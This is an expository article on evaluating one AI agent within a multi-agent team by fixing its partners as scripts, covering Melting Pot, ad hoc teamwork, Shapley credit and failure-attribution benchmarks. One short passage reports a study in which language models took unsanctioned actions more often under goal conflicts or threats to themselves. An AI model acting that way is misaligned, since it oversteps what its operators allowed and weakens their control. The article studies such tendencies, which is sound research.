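# Scripted-partner methods for isolating one agent's disposition in multi-agent evaluations

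## Why fix the partners to test one agent

Scripted-partner methods test a single AI agent that works as part of a group. The evaluator replaces the other participants, or one side of their exchange, with programs whose behaviour stays fixed, runs the task many times, and attributes any remaining variation to the agent being tested. Today the agents are mostly large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, with tools to use and a shared job such as writing software or answering a research question. Evaluators use similar methods for robots and for game-playing programs that learn by trial and error with a score as the reward (reinforcement learning).

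These methods are needed because a team produces a single result, and many combinations of good and bad play by its members could have led to it.

### One result, several suspects

*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) describes a team of agents asked to find which two birthplaces of US presidents lie farthest apart. A code run returned the correct pair, Braintree and Honolulu, but a later agent misread the output as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake carried into the final answer. From the wrong answer alone, an evaluator could not tell whether the cause was this misreading, a bug in the code, or a mistake by the agent that wrote the last message. A team with a weak member can also get full marks if another agent corrects that member's mistakes.

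The obvious reply is to read the log. That helps less than one would hope. The best of the eight methods that Guo and colleagues compared named the responsible agent in 66.8% of failed runs, averaged over five sets. Luo, Ling and Fang (2026), in *CoLFA*, reached just under 70% with Claude Sonnet 5.5 reading 184 failed runs, and about 52% with two lighter models on a set whose runs average 156 steps. (They supplied the task's correct answer for the first set and withheld it for the second, so length alone may not explain the drop.)

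Part of the difficulty is the definition of "responsible." Guo and colleagues count an error as decisive if correcting it, with the earlier steps left alone, would have turned the failure into a success. The corrected run never took place, so a reader of the log has to guess how it would have ended. An evaluator with a scripted partner can run something close to it by changing what one participant does and keeping the rest the same.

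Agents also do better or worse depending on whom they work with, and the log of a single run can't correct for this. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) gave two agents copies of the same small maze, each with about half the cells hidden, and had them find a route to the exit by talking to each other. They tested 32 models, and nearly all of them did worse with a copy of themselves than alone with both half-maps. When OpenAI's o3 worked with the weaker GPT-4.1-mini, the pair averaged 0.77 (1 means that the pair reached the exit) if o3 spoke first and 0.62 if the weaker model did, so neither score measures o3 alone. In one failed exchange between two copies of Grok-3, one copy gave coordinates as row then column and the other read them as column then row, and it is hard to say which was at fault.

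Holding the other players fixed is an old answer to this problem. Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran computer tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players gain by cooperating though each has a reason to cheat. Every entry was a strategy written in advance. Experimental economists have long paired people with computer players, partly to rule out motives that only a human partner would arouse. In robotics, *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2010) describes rescue robots from different parts of the world meeting at an earthquake site, and a pick-up soccer game among robots whose programmers had arranged nothing beforehand. The paper proposes comparing two candidate agents by placing each in the same teams, and emphasizes that such a team player is "fundamentally an individual agent".

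### The terms

A *policy* is a rule that gives an agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, for every history it may see, including those that never come up in the test. A language model with fixed weights, a fixed prompt and fixed settings has a policy in this sense, though nobody could write it out.

The *focal agent* is the agent whose behaviour the evaluation is meant to measure. A *scripted partner* is another participant whose policy the evaluator has fixed in advance, either a short program or a trained network that no longer learns. An *oracle partner* is a scripted partner that plays its part of the task perfectly, for instance by answering every question truthfully and immediately. A *background population* is a held-out set of fixed policies, often trained ones, from which the evaluator draws partners.

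Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) used focal agents and background populations in a 2024 contest for language-model agents, described in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*. They argued that controlled changes in the population let an evaluator "assign credit" to the focal agent. The scheme comes from a suite of test games for reinforcement learning, presented in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), where the score is an average over the focal players only. Background players still affect that score, because a generous one raises the focal agent's return, so their policies must be the same for every agent under comparison.

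*A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a very simple version of the method. The researchers put three small open models, one at a time, into one role of a workflow and kept everything else the same. For debates, a reference model wrote the other debaters' messages once, and each tested model received the same saved messages. This is more rigid than using a scripted partner, because saved messages cannot react to what the tested model does. It keeps the comparison clean but doesn't show how a model handles replies to its own messages.

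*Competence* is the ability to carry out the actions a task requires, whether or not the agent chooses to. A *disposition* is a stable tendency to choose one way rather than another when ability and information would allow either. Much recent work uses "capability" and "propensity" for roughly this pair. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists 28 propensities and separates cooperativeness, a preference for joint outcomes, from altruism, which is placing value on what others gain. An agent that readily helps its partner could have either propensity, so "helpful" describes only its conduct.

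*Self-play* means evaluating an agent with copies of itself or with the partners it trained with. Reinforcement learning researchers mostly use the second sense. For example, *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) uses "self-play score" for the score agents achieve with their training partners. For language models, *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) counts two instances of one model with the same prompt as self-play even when they have different roles, because a company may tune a model to work well with its own copies. *Cross-play* pairs agents that were trained or produced independently.

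The two scores can differ widely because of *conventions*, arbitrary ways of acting or signalling that work only if both partners use them. For example, two card-playing programs that trained together may have settled on a hint about red cards as the signal to discard, which a new partner has no way of knowing. *Zero-shot coordination* is the problem of coordinating at first meeting with an agent that was developed separately, perhaps under a general learning rule that both sides agreed on. In the procedure in *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025), the parties agree on the rule but not on random seeds, train separately, and meet only at the test. *Ad hoc teamwork* is the problem of cooperating with unfamiliar teammates without prior coordination. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (2022) describes the two problems as closely related, and the boundary is loose in practice. However, an ad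 hoc teammate, such as an old program that nobody can change any more, need not have accepted any common rule.

### One asks, the other answers

In a hypothetical task with two roles, one agent lacks a piece of information and has to ask for it, and the other holds it and has to answer. The task succeeds if the first agent asks and the second answers. Model A asks in 90% of runs and answers 40% of the requests it receives, while Model B asks in 50% of runs and answers 95%.

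In self-play, success requires a request and then an answer, so the success rate is the asking rate times the answering rate. That is 0.90 × 0.40 = 0.36 for A and 0.50 × 0.95 = 0.475 for B. With a hundred runs per model, this gap is about 1.7 standard errors, which chance alone could produce, so the two models look alike. Many other models would also score 36%, such as one that asks 60% of the time and answers 60% of the time, or one that asks 40% of the time and answers 90% of the time.

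A script can take over one role. The score is then the model's answering rate if the script always asks, or its asking rate if the script always answers.

| Who plays | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| The model in both roles (self-play) | 36% | 47.5% |
| Script asks, model answers | 40% | 95% |
| Model asks, script answers | 90% | 50% |

With the scripted asker, the same hundred runs now separate the models by about ten standard errors. The table also shows which skill to improve in each model. If A learned to ask every time, its self-play score would rise only from 36% to 40%, but if it learned to answer every time, the score would rise to 90%. B's score would rise to 95% with perfect asking but only to 50% with perfect answering. If A asks and B answers, the pair succeeds in 85.5% of runs, compared with 20% when they swap roles.

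In a toy case like this, counting requests and answers in the self-play log would work. But B's log would contain requests from only half the runs, and B would have chosen their timing and wording. A model may also answer its own requests at a different rate than it answers requests from others. The scripted asker sends the same requests to both models.

The multiplication assumes that a model's rates do not depend on its partner, which may not hold for real agents. A script may word its requests more clearly than A does, and A may answer it more often for that reason. Comparing the product of the two scripted scores with the self-play score partially checks this assumption. The two match here because the example makes that assumption. If A scored 20% in self-play instead, that would suggest the scripts had removed something that affects how A behaves with its own copy. A match would be weaker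 evidence than a mismatch, since two errors can cancel.

### From a choice to a disposition

The scripted asker rules out the possibility that A's answering rate is low because nobody asked, but other explanations remain. A may be reluctant to share, or it may overlook requests in the middle of a long message. It may have misread the rules and think that answering uses up a turn. It may also believe that the partner is a rival or already has the information. Any of these can produce a 40% rate, but only reluctance is a disposition against sharing. Overlooking a request is a lapse of competence, and an agent with a false belief about its partner may be acting sensibly given that belief.

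The innocent explanations are common enough to take seriously. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorted 456 records of runs in which agents failed to exchange or use each other's reasoning. In 186 of them, an agent contributed little or nothing, sometimes sending a blank message. In 98, the agents had understood the task or its terms differently, and in 29, one agent held relevant information and did not pass it on clearly. These labels describe what happened but don't identify the cause, since a blank message looks the same whatever produced it.

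Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, in effect ran a large version of the asking-and-answering task. Ten copies of one model needed information from each other, lost nothing by sharing it, and were told to maximise the group's revenue. Groups of o3 agents completed 16.9% as many tasks as perfect play would. When software made all the requests, the figure was 15.2%. When software did all the answering, it was 94.9%. The problem was therefore in how the agents answered, and better requests would not have helped. Yadav and colleagues write that agents "choose not to (or fail to)" send what others ask for, and these three figures don't show which.

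To find out why A leaves requests unanswered, the evaluator has to change the conditions and see whether the answering rate changes. If the rate rises from 40% to 90% when the request is moved to the last line of the message, A was mostly overlooking it. Suppose instead that the rate stays near 40% wherever the request appears, after a plain reminder that answering carries no penalty, and after a statement that the partner lacks the information and is on the same team. Reluctance is then a much more likely explanation, though still an inference. The average can also be misleading. A model that answers every short request and no long ones will score 40% if four in ten requests are short, but it has no general tendency to withhold information.

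*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this kind of inference. In one example, a system that prefers red must pick the fuller of two pots. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice, but if the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference does. Failing the first item therefore gives little information about the strength of the preference, while failing the first and passing the second places it between two bounds. The paper gives each item a range of propensity within which success is likely, then finds the single value for a model that best fits its successes and failures over many items. It also keeps the items easy so that failures don't come from lack of ability.

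*Propensity Inference* (2026) applies similar logic to an agent's surroundings by varying features of the test environments. It found that language models took unsanctioned actions more often when the scenario contained a conflict of goals or a threat to the AI. A rate from any one of those scenarios would have combined the model's tendency with the scenario's effect on it.

Calling model A reluctant also implies a prediction about how it will behave in untested conditions. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested their estimates this way, and values from one benchmark did predict behaviour on held-out tasks. However, they had prompted their models toward one pole or the other beforehand, so they knew roughly what they should find. An evaluator who measures a 40% answering rate in a model that has not been prompted this way has no expected result to check it against.

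## Deciding what the comparison measures

Suppose a model answers 40% of the requests from a scripted partner. An evaluator can compare that rate with another model's rate under the same script, with the same model's rate under a different script, or with the best result any model could get from that partner. The evaluator can also ignore the model's score and look at how the partner fared. These comparisons measure different things, and a model that does well in one may do badly in another.

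| Question | What stays the same | What the evaluator compares |
|---|---|---|
| Does the team do better with this agent or that one? | Task and teammates | Team scores with each candidate |
| Does the agent treat different partners differently? | Task and focal agent | The agent's conduct with each type of partner |
| How far does the agent fall short of what was possible? | Task and partner | The agent's score and the best reachable score |
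| What does the agent do to the others? | Task and other participants | The others' scores with each candidate |

### Swapping one agent for another

Stone and colleagues wrote out a design for the first question as a procedure called Evaluate. It needs two candidates, a supply of tasks and a pool of possible teammates. Each round goes as follows:

1. Draw a task.
2. Draw a team of two or more agents from the pool whose expected score on that task reaches a set minimum.
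3. Remove one member at random.
4. Put the first candidate in the empty place, run the task, and add the score to that candidate's total.
5. Do the same with the second candidate, keeping the task and the remaining teammates.

After many rounds, the candidate with the larger total counts as the better ad hoc team player for those tasks and that pool. A hard task or a weak teammate affects both candidates, so much of its effect cancels out when their totals are compared. The candidates know the range of tasks and the pool, but not which teammates they will meet. The evaluator has to decide how many rounds are enough and how large a gap matters, because the procedure has no rule for either. It also does not use the original team's score, which would show whether either candidate improves on the agent it replaced.

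The minimum in step 2 excludes teams that could not do the task, but to apply it the evaluator must already know roughly what each team scores, and a pool of 20 agents contains 190 pairs and 1,140 trios. The minimum also applies to the team before any member leaves. If the remaining members can reach it by themselves, a candidate that does nothing will look adequate. (Stone and colleagues mention foraging as a task that one agent might manage alone.) And if the full team passed because its members share a convention, the test partly measures whether a newcomer can guess that convention. In a pool of card-playing programs, pairs that trained together would pass most easily, so the minimum would tend to select teammates with private signals.

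An average over the pool can also hide how an agent responds to different partners. Suppose half of the scripted partners answered the model's earlier requests and half ignored them. One model answers 60% of requests from both kinds of partner. Another answers 90% of requests from partners that helped it and 30% from those that didn't. Both models average 60%, but if helpful partners made up 80% of the pool, the second would lead by 78% to 60%, so the ranking depends on the evaluator's choice of pool. To find out whether the second model reciprocates, the evaluator should vary only whether the partner answers the model's earlier requests, keep the rest of the script the same, and report the two rates separately.

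### Treating the partners as part of the game

In 2021, *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* put the use of fixed partners into mathematical form. The starting point is a game for N players. The evaluator marks m of them as focal and fills the other seats with policies drawn from a background population. A fixed policy responds to events by a rule, as the game itself does, so the evaluator can count the background players as part of the environment. Averaging over their possible moves turns the N-player game into an m-player one. The score is the average expected return of the focal players alone:

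score = (1/m) × (c₁E[R₁] + c₂E[R₂] + … + c_N E[R_N])

Here Rᵢ is player i's total reward, E means the expected value, and cᵢ is 1 for a focal player and 0 for a background player.

With one focal player, the reduced game is an ordinary single-agent problem, and any difference between two candidates' expected scores comes from the candidates. The average score of several focal players is a joint result again, so it doesn't isolate an individual. A joint result suited the paper's purpose of comparing training methods that each produce a whole population.

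The one-player case also makes the third question in the table precise. A *best response* is the policy that earns the most against a given set of partner policies under a stated objective. In the reduced game, it is the policy with the highest expected score. Melting Pot approximated it by training a separate agent, called an exploiter, on each test scenario for up to a billion steps. Some exploiters scored lower than agents that had never seen the scenario. In King of the Hill, a team contest for territory, the background players were too strong for the exploiters to learn well against them. In Clean Up, where berries stop growing unless someone cleans the river, selfish training failed because the game requires cooperation. A small measured shortfall may therefore mean only that the exploiter was a poor approximation of the best response.

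The shortfall also depends on what the agent could have known. Suppose half the partners in a pool expect the focal agent to choose red, the other half expect blue, and the agent gets one choice with no warning. An agent that knew which color its partner expected could succeed every time, while one that did not could expect to succeed only half the time. An agent that scores 50% therefore falls 50 points short of the best possible score with that knowledge, but matches the best expected score without it.

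What the comparison measures also depends on the objective used for scoring. Stone and colleagues describe a game in which a "teacher" and a "learner" take turns pulling the arms of a slot machine to maximise their combined winnings. The teacher knows what each of three arms pays on average. The learner can use only the two poorer arms, and it always pulls the one that has paid best so far. Acting alone, the teacher would always pull the best arm. With the learner watching, the pair may win more if the teacher pulls a poorer arm to show the learner which of its two is better. Scoring the teacher only on its own winnings would penalise this teamwork.

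### Visitors, residents and copies

A Melting Pot scenario is in *visitor* mode when background players outnumber focal ones. This often tests whether a newcomer can pick up the customs of the majority. In *resident* mode, the focal players are the majority, and the scenario usually tests whether they keep cooperating when a few unfamiliar players are present. *Universalization* mode has no background players. The evaluator samples one focal policy and puts a copy in every seat to see what would happen if everyone behaved that way.

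An invented example shows how one agent can rank differently across the modes. Eight players play the prisoner's dilemma, each meeting every other player once. If both players in a meeting cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. The background players always cooperate, and the table gives the focal players' average points per meeting.

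| Mode | Focal players | Focal agent always defects | Focal agent always cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visitor | 1 of 8 | 5.00 | 3.00 |
| Resident | 7 of 8 | 1.57 | 3.00 |
| Universalization | 8 of 8 | 1.00 | 3.00 |

The defector wins as a lone visitor because it has seven cooperators to exploit, but as a resident it mostly meets other defectors. Division of labour can produce a similar reversal even when no agent is trying to exploit the others. In one Melting Pot game about running chemical reactions, agents trained with the OPRE method did well in self-play and in the other scenarios but poorly in universalization. Some had learned specialised roles that relied on others doing the rest of the work.

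The visitor row also shows why focal return is a bad measure of cooperativeness, since it rewards exploitation whenever the partners allow it. Melting Pot reports a similar pattern, with agents trained on their own reward scoring higher overall in the test scenarios than agents trained on the group's average reward. In a stag hunt, a game where cooperation gives the highest reward but is risky, two kinds of group-trained agents matched their selfish counterparts in self-play. With unfamiliar partners they did little better than random play, because they had learned only to cooperate and defectors exploited them.

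To measure the effect on others, the evaluator can average the background players' returns instead. The group-trained agents usually scored higher on this measure. However, an agent that lets others exploit it also raises their returns. In a game based on chicken, where both players lose most if neither gives way, the group-trained agents greatly increased the background players' average return but distributed the returns slightly less equally, probably because only some background players found a group-trained agent to exploit. The evaluator therefore can't tell from a partner's high return whether the agent was deliberately generous or unable to defend itself.

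### Why credit does not add up

An agent's contribution depends on its partner, so an evaluator can't assign it a fixed number of points. In the ask-and-answer task, replacing an answerer who responds to 40% of requests with one who responds to 95% adds 49.5 points when the asker asks in 90% of runs, but only 27.5 points when the asker asks in 50%. The better answerer is equally skilled in both cases but receives more requests in the first.

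Suppose the team starts with the 50% asker and the 40% answerer, and the evaluator replaces both. Success rises from 20% to 85.5%, a gain of 65.5 points. Replacing only the asker would have added 16 points, and replacing only the answerer would have added 27.5. The remaining 22 points appear only when both are replaced.

The *Shapley value*, from cooperative game theory, is one way to divide such gains. Each member's share is the average of what it adds on joining, taken over every order in which the members could join. If the better asker joins first, it adds 16 points and the better answerer then adds 49.5. In the other order, the answerer adds 27.5 and the asker adds 38. The averages are 27 points for the asker and 38.5 for the answerer, which sum to 65.5. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) applies the same calculation to the individual actions in one run, so that their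 shares add up to the difference the actions made together.

The shares always sum correctly, but they depend on what replaces an agent that has "not joined." The calculation above used a weaker agent as the replacement. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) lists other options for language-model teams. It replays the original run up to the absent agent's first turn. From then on, that agent does nothing, follows a frozen reference policy, or has its output masked, while the remaining agents write new messages.

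Doing nothing is a poor baseline for the ask-and-answer task. Model A asks in 90% of runs and answers 40% of requests, so it succeeds in 36% of runs when paired with a copy of itself. If either copy does nothing, the success rate is zero, and the Shapley value therefore gives each copy 18 percentage points. Any pair of rates that multiply to 36% would give the same split, so the split doesn't show that Model A is weaker at answering. An equal split is a reasonable way to share a reward, since the team needs both roles. *Shapley-Coop* (2025) reaches one in a two-agent example, where the purpose is to set payments that make self-interested agents cooperate.

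The amount of computation is another problem, because a team of ten has 1,024 possible subsets. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) calls the full calculation intractable for its language-model teams and instead removes one agent at a time from a finished run. In the ask-and-answer case, this shortcut would credit each copy of Model A with the whole 36 points, so the combined credit would be twice the points available. The difficulty disappears only when agents don't affect the value of each other's work, but in most teamwork worth evaluating they do. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) builds a case without these effects to check its method against the Shapley value. Three agents solve separate parts of a medical question, and a final step combines the parts without interaction.

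For an evaluator interested in one agent's disposition, I would be wary of any single credit score.

 The separate effects of 27.5 and 49.5 points, each with the partner's asking rate beside it, are more informative than their average.

### Effects that run through other agents

An agent's action can affect the result directly, or indirectly by changing what the other agents do next. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023) separates these routes in a simulated hospital, where an AI recommends treatments for a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and a clinician can override it. Suppose the AI recommended treatment C, the patient did badly, and recommending treatment E would probably have led to a better outcome. That could be because E is the better treatment, or because recommending E would have led the clinician to do something different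 that helped the patient.

The paper measures the second route using three versions of events. In the actual run, the AI recommends C. In another version, it recommends E and everyone reacts naturally. In the third, the AI's actions stay as they were in the actual run, but the clinician makes the moves he or she would have made after E. The clinician-specific effect is the difference in outcome between this third version and the actual run.

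The clinician-specific effect can be large. The researchers collected alternative actions that would have raised the chance of success by at least 80 percentage points. In simulations with a fairly trusting clinician, close to 40% of the AI's actions in this set had a clinician-specific effect above 75 points. These estimates require a causal model of the simulation, since nobody can observe the same run twice with the same luck. They also require an assumption about how chance affects each variable, and in a separate test the errors grew considerably when that assumption was wrong.

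*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) divides the total effect of an action into the part that runs through agents' later decisions and the part that runs through the environment. In one example, a clinician accepted an AI's advice to use mechanical ventilation, and the treatment later failed. Giving drugs to raise blood pressure instead would have had an estimated 82% chance of success. About 45.6% of the effect of switching treatments ran through later decisions by the clinician and the AI, and 54.4% ran through the patient's condition.

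The first part includes the clinician's own later decisions as well as the AI's reactions, so the paper uses the Shapley value to divide it further. A clinician who could foresee everything except how the AI would respond would bear 73.5% of the blame, leaving 26.5% for the AI's reactions. The paper needs this division because effects measured one agent at a time don't add up to the joint effect here either. Across 8,728 alternative actions, the separate clinician and AI effects missed their joint effect by as much as 95%.

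When a scripted partner responds to what the focal agent does, the focal agent can still affect the outcome through its partner's reactions. For example, a scripted answerer still turns a request into an answer. However, the script keeps the partner the same when the focal agent is replaced. Replacing Model A with Model B in self-play changes both the requests and the agent that responds to them, whereas with a scripted partner it changes only the requests.

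Saved messages don't change in response to the agent, so a test that uses them would hide a talent for persuasion or intimidation. A responsive script would reveal such a talent only if it were written so that persuasion or intimidation could change the partner's replies.

### Which agent caused this failure?

Research on failure attribution examines single failed runs, while the methods above mostly measure averages. Much of this research uses the Who&When benchmark, which labels the earliest step whose correction would have prevented the failure, and the agent that took it. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, trace how mistakes spread from step to step and then ask a language model which repair would have worked. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, built another benchmark,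 TraceElephant, with complete records of what each agent received and a way to rerun the system.

| Failed runs | Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, hand-designed team (58) | Random guess | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| | Liao and colleagues | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| Who&When, automatically assembled teams (126) | Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% |
| | Liao and colleagues | 66.7% | 50.0% |
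| TraceElephant (220) | Agents' outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| | Full records | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| | Full records and re-running | 66.7% | 33.3% |

The two benchmarks aren't directly comparable. Unlike Liao and colleagues' method, the TraceElephant methods had the task's correct answer. The benchmarks also assign blame differently. If one agent invents a fact and a later fact-checking agent lets it through, Chen and colleagues blame the checker, because the run was still recoverable until then. Under the Who&When rule, the blame would fall on the invention if correcting it would have saved the run.

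Experts often disagree even when they work from the same instructions. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) had three specialists mark every step that contributed to failure in 289 runs. All three agreed on only 16.2% of the marked steps, and 56.1% were marked by just one specialist. The paper concludes that accuracy was low in earlier tests because they required a single cause, and that the models are capable enough. That seems too strong, since models also miss clear cases, but the labels are certainly part of the problem.

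In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 29 Who&When cases and found the official label uncertain in 14. GPT-5 named the labelled step in 7% of the uncertain cases and 53% of the others. In one run, either of two agents could have prevented the mistake. A coordinating agent told a web-browsing agent to click a control that did not exist, and the browsing agent clicked an unrelated one without reporting the problem.

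To test whether a suspect instruction or plan caused a failure, Ma and colleagues edit it, keep everything before it, and run the team again from that point. On two sets of tasks, this turned 18% and 28% of failed attempts into successes, and sometimes several different edits each repaired the same failure. A successful repair shows that a change at that point can be enough for the team to succeed, but not that the agent there was the only one at fault or that it tends to make such mistakes.

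To avoid disputed labels, *Who&When Pro* replays the start of a successful run, inserts one error, and lets the run fail. This produced 12,326 failures with a known cause, but an inserted error may be easier or harder to spot than one an agent makes by itself.

All of these re-running methods depend on restoring the earlier situation correctly. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) tested this on 24 saved states of a simulated environment whose tools sometimes fail at random, with a fixed program in place of a language model. Copies of each state, given the same random seed as the original run, agreed with each other in all 24 cases, but they departed from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had omitted the current position in the random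 number sequence, and restoring it removed every difference.

The final grades were identical throughout, so a check on outcomes alone would have missed the fault. Before putting a new agent into a saved run, an evaluator can look for this problem by repeating the run with the original agent and comparing the steps. Companies that host language models may not allow exact repetition, in which case the evaluator has to run each version many times and compare the distributions.

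## Choosing and building the partners

An evaluator can make a fixed partner from one line of code, a trained network, a prompted language model or the saved text of an earlier run. Each option rules out some explanations for the focal agent's behaviour and introduces others.

| Partner | What stays the same between runs | Main distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Constant rule | Every move | The focal agent's conduct has no effect on it |
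| Reactive rule | The rule linking events to moves | Different focal agents meet different moves |
| Oracle partner | Perfect play of one role | No errors, delays or vague replies to cope with |
| Trained population | The networks' weights | Habits shared by agents with similar training |
| Imitation of human play | The networks' weights | Unreliable in situations that people rarely reached |
| Language model with a role | Prompt, model and settings | Wording and choices vary by chance |
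| Replayed transcript | The saved text | Saved messages can't answer new ones |

### Rules that ignore the focal agent and rules that react

A partner that follows a constant rule makes the same move whatever happens. It might always ask, always cooperate or always pull the third lever. Every focal agent faces identical moves, so a difference between two agents can't come from the partner. But an agent that shares information in the hope of getting help later has no reason to keep sharing once it notices that the partner never changes.

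When a partner follows a reactive rule, its behaviour depends on the focal agent, even though the evaluator has fixed the rule. *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library for research on ad hoc teamwork, includes a hand-written partner called Entitled for a game in which agents gather food on a grid. Entitled picks two squares beside a piece of food and waits for its teammate to step onto one before it approaches the other. It is therefore active with a focal agent that steps forward promptly and idle with one that hangs back.

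This can change a measured rate. The earlier model answers 90% of requests after help and 30% after a refusal, so it answers 60% in an evenly split pool. Suppose it is instead paired with a single script that answers a request only if the model answered the script's last one. If h is the model's long-run answering rate, the script also answers at rate h, so h = 0.9h + 0.3(1 − h), which gives h = 0.75. The model's measured rate is 15 points higher, though its tendencies haven't changed. In a short test, the rate also depends on the script's opening move. Over the first five rounds, the model answers 82% of requests on average if the script opens by helping and 54% if it opens by refusing.

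Reporting the two rates separately avoids much of this problem, because they stay at 90% and 30% under either script. If an agent remembers more than the last round, the comparisons would need to match longer histories.

### Perfect partners and difficult ones

An oracle partner rules out the partner's mistakes as an explanation for failure. Yadav and colleagues used a perfect-play policy for this when they automated one side of their information exchange. However, an agent that copes badly with late or ambiguous replies can still get full marks with such a partner. Perfect play also needs a single definition, since a partner that follows one convention flawlessly is little use to an agent that has learned another.

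*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) uses three versions of each task. In the first, a language model works alone with all the facts. In the second, it has a scripted teammate that behaves well. In the third, the scripted teammate creates a problem, for example by withholding a key fact or pushing for an unsafe shortcut. The researchers score a model only on tasks it passed alone, and they attribute any drop in score between the second and third versions to how it handled the problem.

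Suppose a model passes 80 of 100 tasks alone, and of those 80 it passes 76 with the good teammate and 40 with the difficult one. Neither a lack of skill at the tasks nor a general inability to work with a teammate can explain the drop from 76 to 40. But the drop doesn't show whether the model missed the problem or saw it and went along with the teammate. Comparing models also takes care because they may pass different tasks alone, and a weaker model may pass mostly easy ones. An evaluator could restrict the comparison to tasks that both models passed alone.

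### Do the partners really differ?

Hand-written scripts cover only the behaviour that someone thought of, so researchers often train partners by reinforcement learning. They repeat the training with different random seeds and sometimes keep half-trained versions as less skilled partners. Partners trained in similar ways may still share habits.

The choice of family affects scores. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) tested the same agents with both kinds of partner, and they did moderately better with trained partners they had never met than with rule-based ones. The agents didn't improve much as they gained experience of a partner of either kind, so that finding didn't depend on the family.

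*JaxAHT* uses a matrix to check whether its test partners differ. It trains a separate agent with each partner alone for 10 million steps, as an approximate best response, then runs every partner with every response. Rows of the matrix are partners and columns are responses, so the diagonal holds the matched pairs. The scores below are invented, for a cooking game that awards 20 points per dish.

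| Partner | Response trained for onion carrier 1 | Response trained for onion carrier 2 | Response trained for plate carrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onion carrier 1 | 200 | 180 | 40 |
| Onion carrier 2 | 180 | 160 | 40 |
| Plate carrier | 20 | 20 | 100 |

A strong diagonal means each partner scores well with its own response and poorly with the others, so an agent needs several distinct ways of playing to do well across the set. Here the plate carrier needs its own response, but each onion carrier also does well with the response trained for the other, so the two count as nearly one partner. The real matrices generally had stronger diagonals, with some blocks of high scores off the diagonal, especially among partners of the same type.

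A strong diagonal can also mislead, because a response trained with one partner may be so brittle that it fails with another that behaves almost identically. The researchers therefore trained a classifier to identify which pair had produced a record of play, and the records fell into largely separate groups. However, a classifier can pick up trivial habits that no teammate needs to respond to, so neither check is enough alone.

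The matrix also gives the upper bound for normalising scores. The library divides the focal agent's return with each partner by the highest return that any response achieved with that partner, then averages the ratios with equal weight. In the example, 90 points is a poor result with the first onion carrier (90/200 = 0.45) and a good one with the plate carrier (90/100 = 0.90). The bound for the second onion carrier is 180, because the response to the first onion carrier did better with this partner than the partner's own response did.

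Even the highest return in a row can be too low as an upper bound. In *JaxAHT*, some agents under test beat it, as with the exploiters in Melting Pot. *JaxAHT* suggests that training with many partners had taught these agents skills that are hard to learn from one difficult partner, and it raises the bounds to the best returns seen. An agent's normalised score can therefore fall when a stronger agent joins the comparison.

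### Building variety on purpose

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ZSC-Eval*, generate partners by giving them different preferences. Most of their tests use Overcooked, a game in which cooks share a kitchen and deliver dishes. A partner's reward is

r + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_mφ_m

where r is the ordinary game reward, φⱼ records whether event j has just occurred (such as picking up a plate), and wⱼ is the partner's liking or dislike for that event. Limits on the size and number of the weights exclude very odd behaviour, and the game reward discourages sabotage. The other cook trains alongside the partner but receives only the game reward, so it becomes an approximate best response.

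Random preferences produce many candidate partners that have the same best response. One partner might fetch onions from the left and another from the right, while the focal agent's best job is to carry plates in both cases. Wang and colleagues therefore choose partners whose best responses differ. They represent each response as a vector of how often each event occurs in its play, and build a matrix of the dot products between these vectors. The matrix's determinant is large when the vectors point in different directions and zero when two of them coincide. For two vectors of length 1 with dot product s, the determinant is 1 − s², which is about 0.10 when s is 0.95 and 0.96 when s is 0.2. They sample many subsets of partners, favouring large determinants, and keep the best one. They then add earlier versions of the chosen partners that earn about half as much reward with the same responses.

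The paper acknowledges that the result depends on the designer's list of events. The counts also ignore order and timing, so two responses that differ only in when they hand over a plate would look identical. For the final score, Wang and colleagues divide the agent's return by the best response's return and average the middle half of the results. This makes the score more stable but discards the worst quarter, which could contain the partners that the agent treats badly. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting the spread as well.

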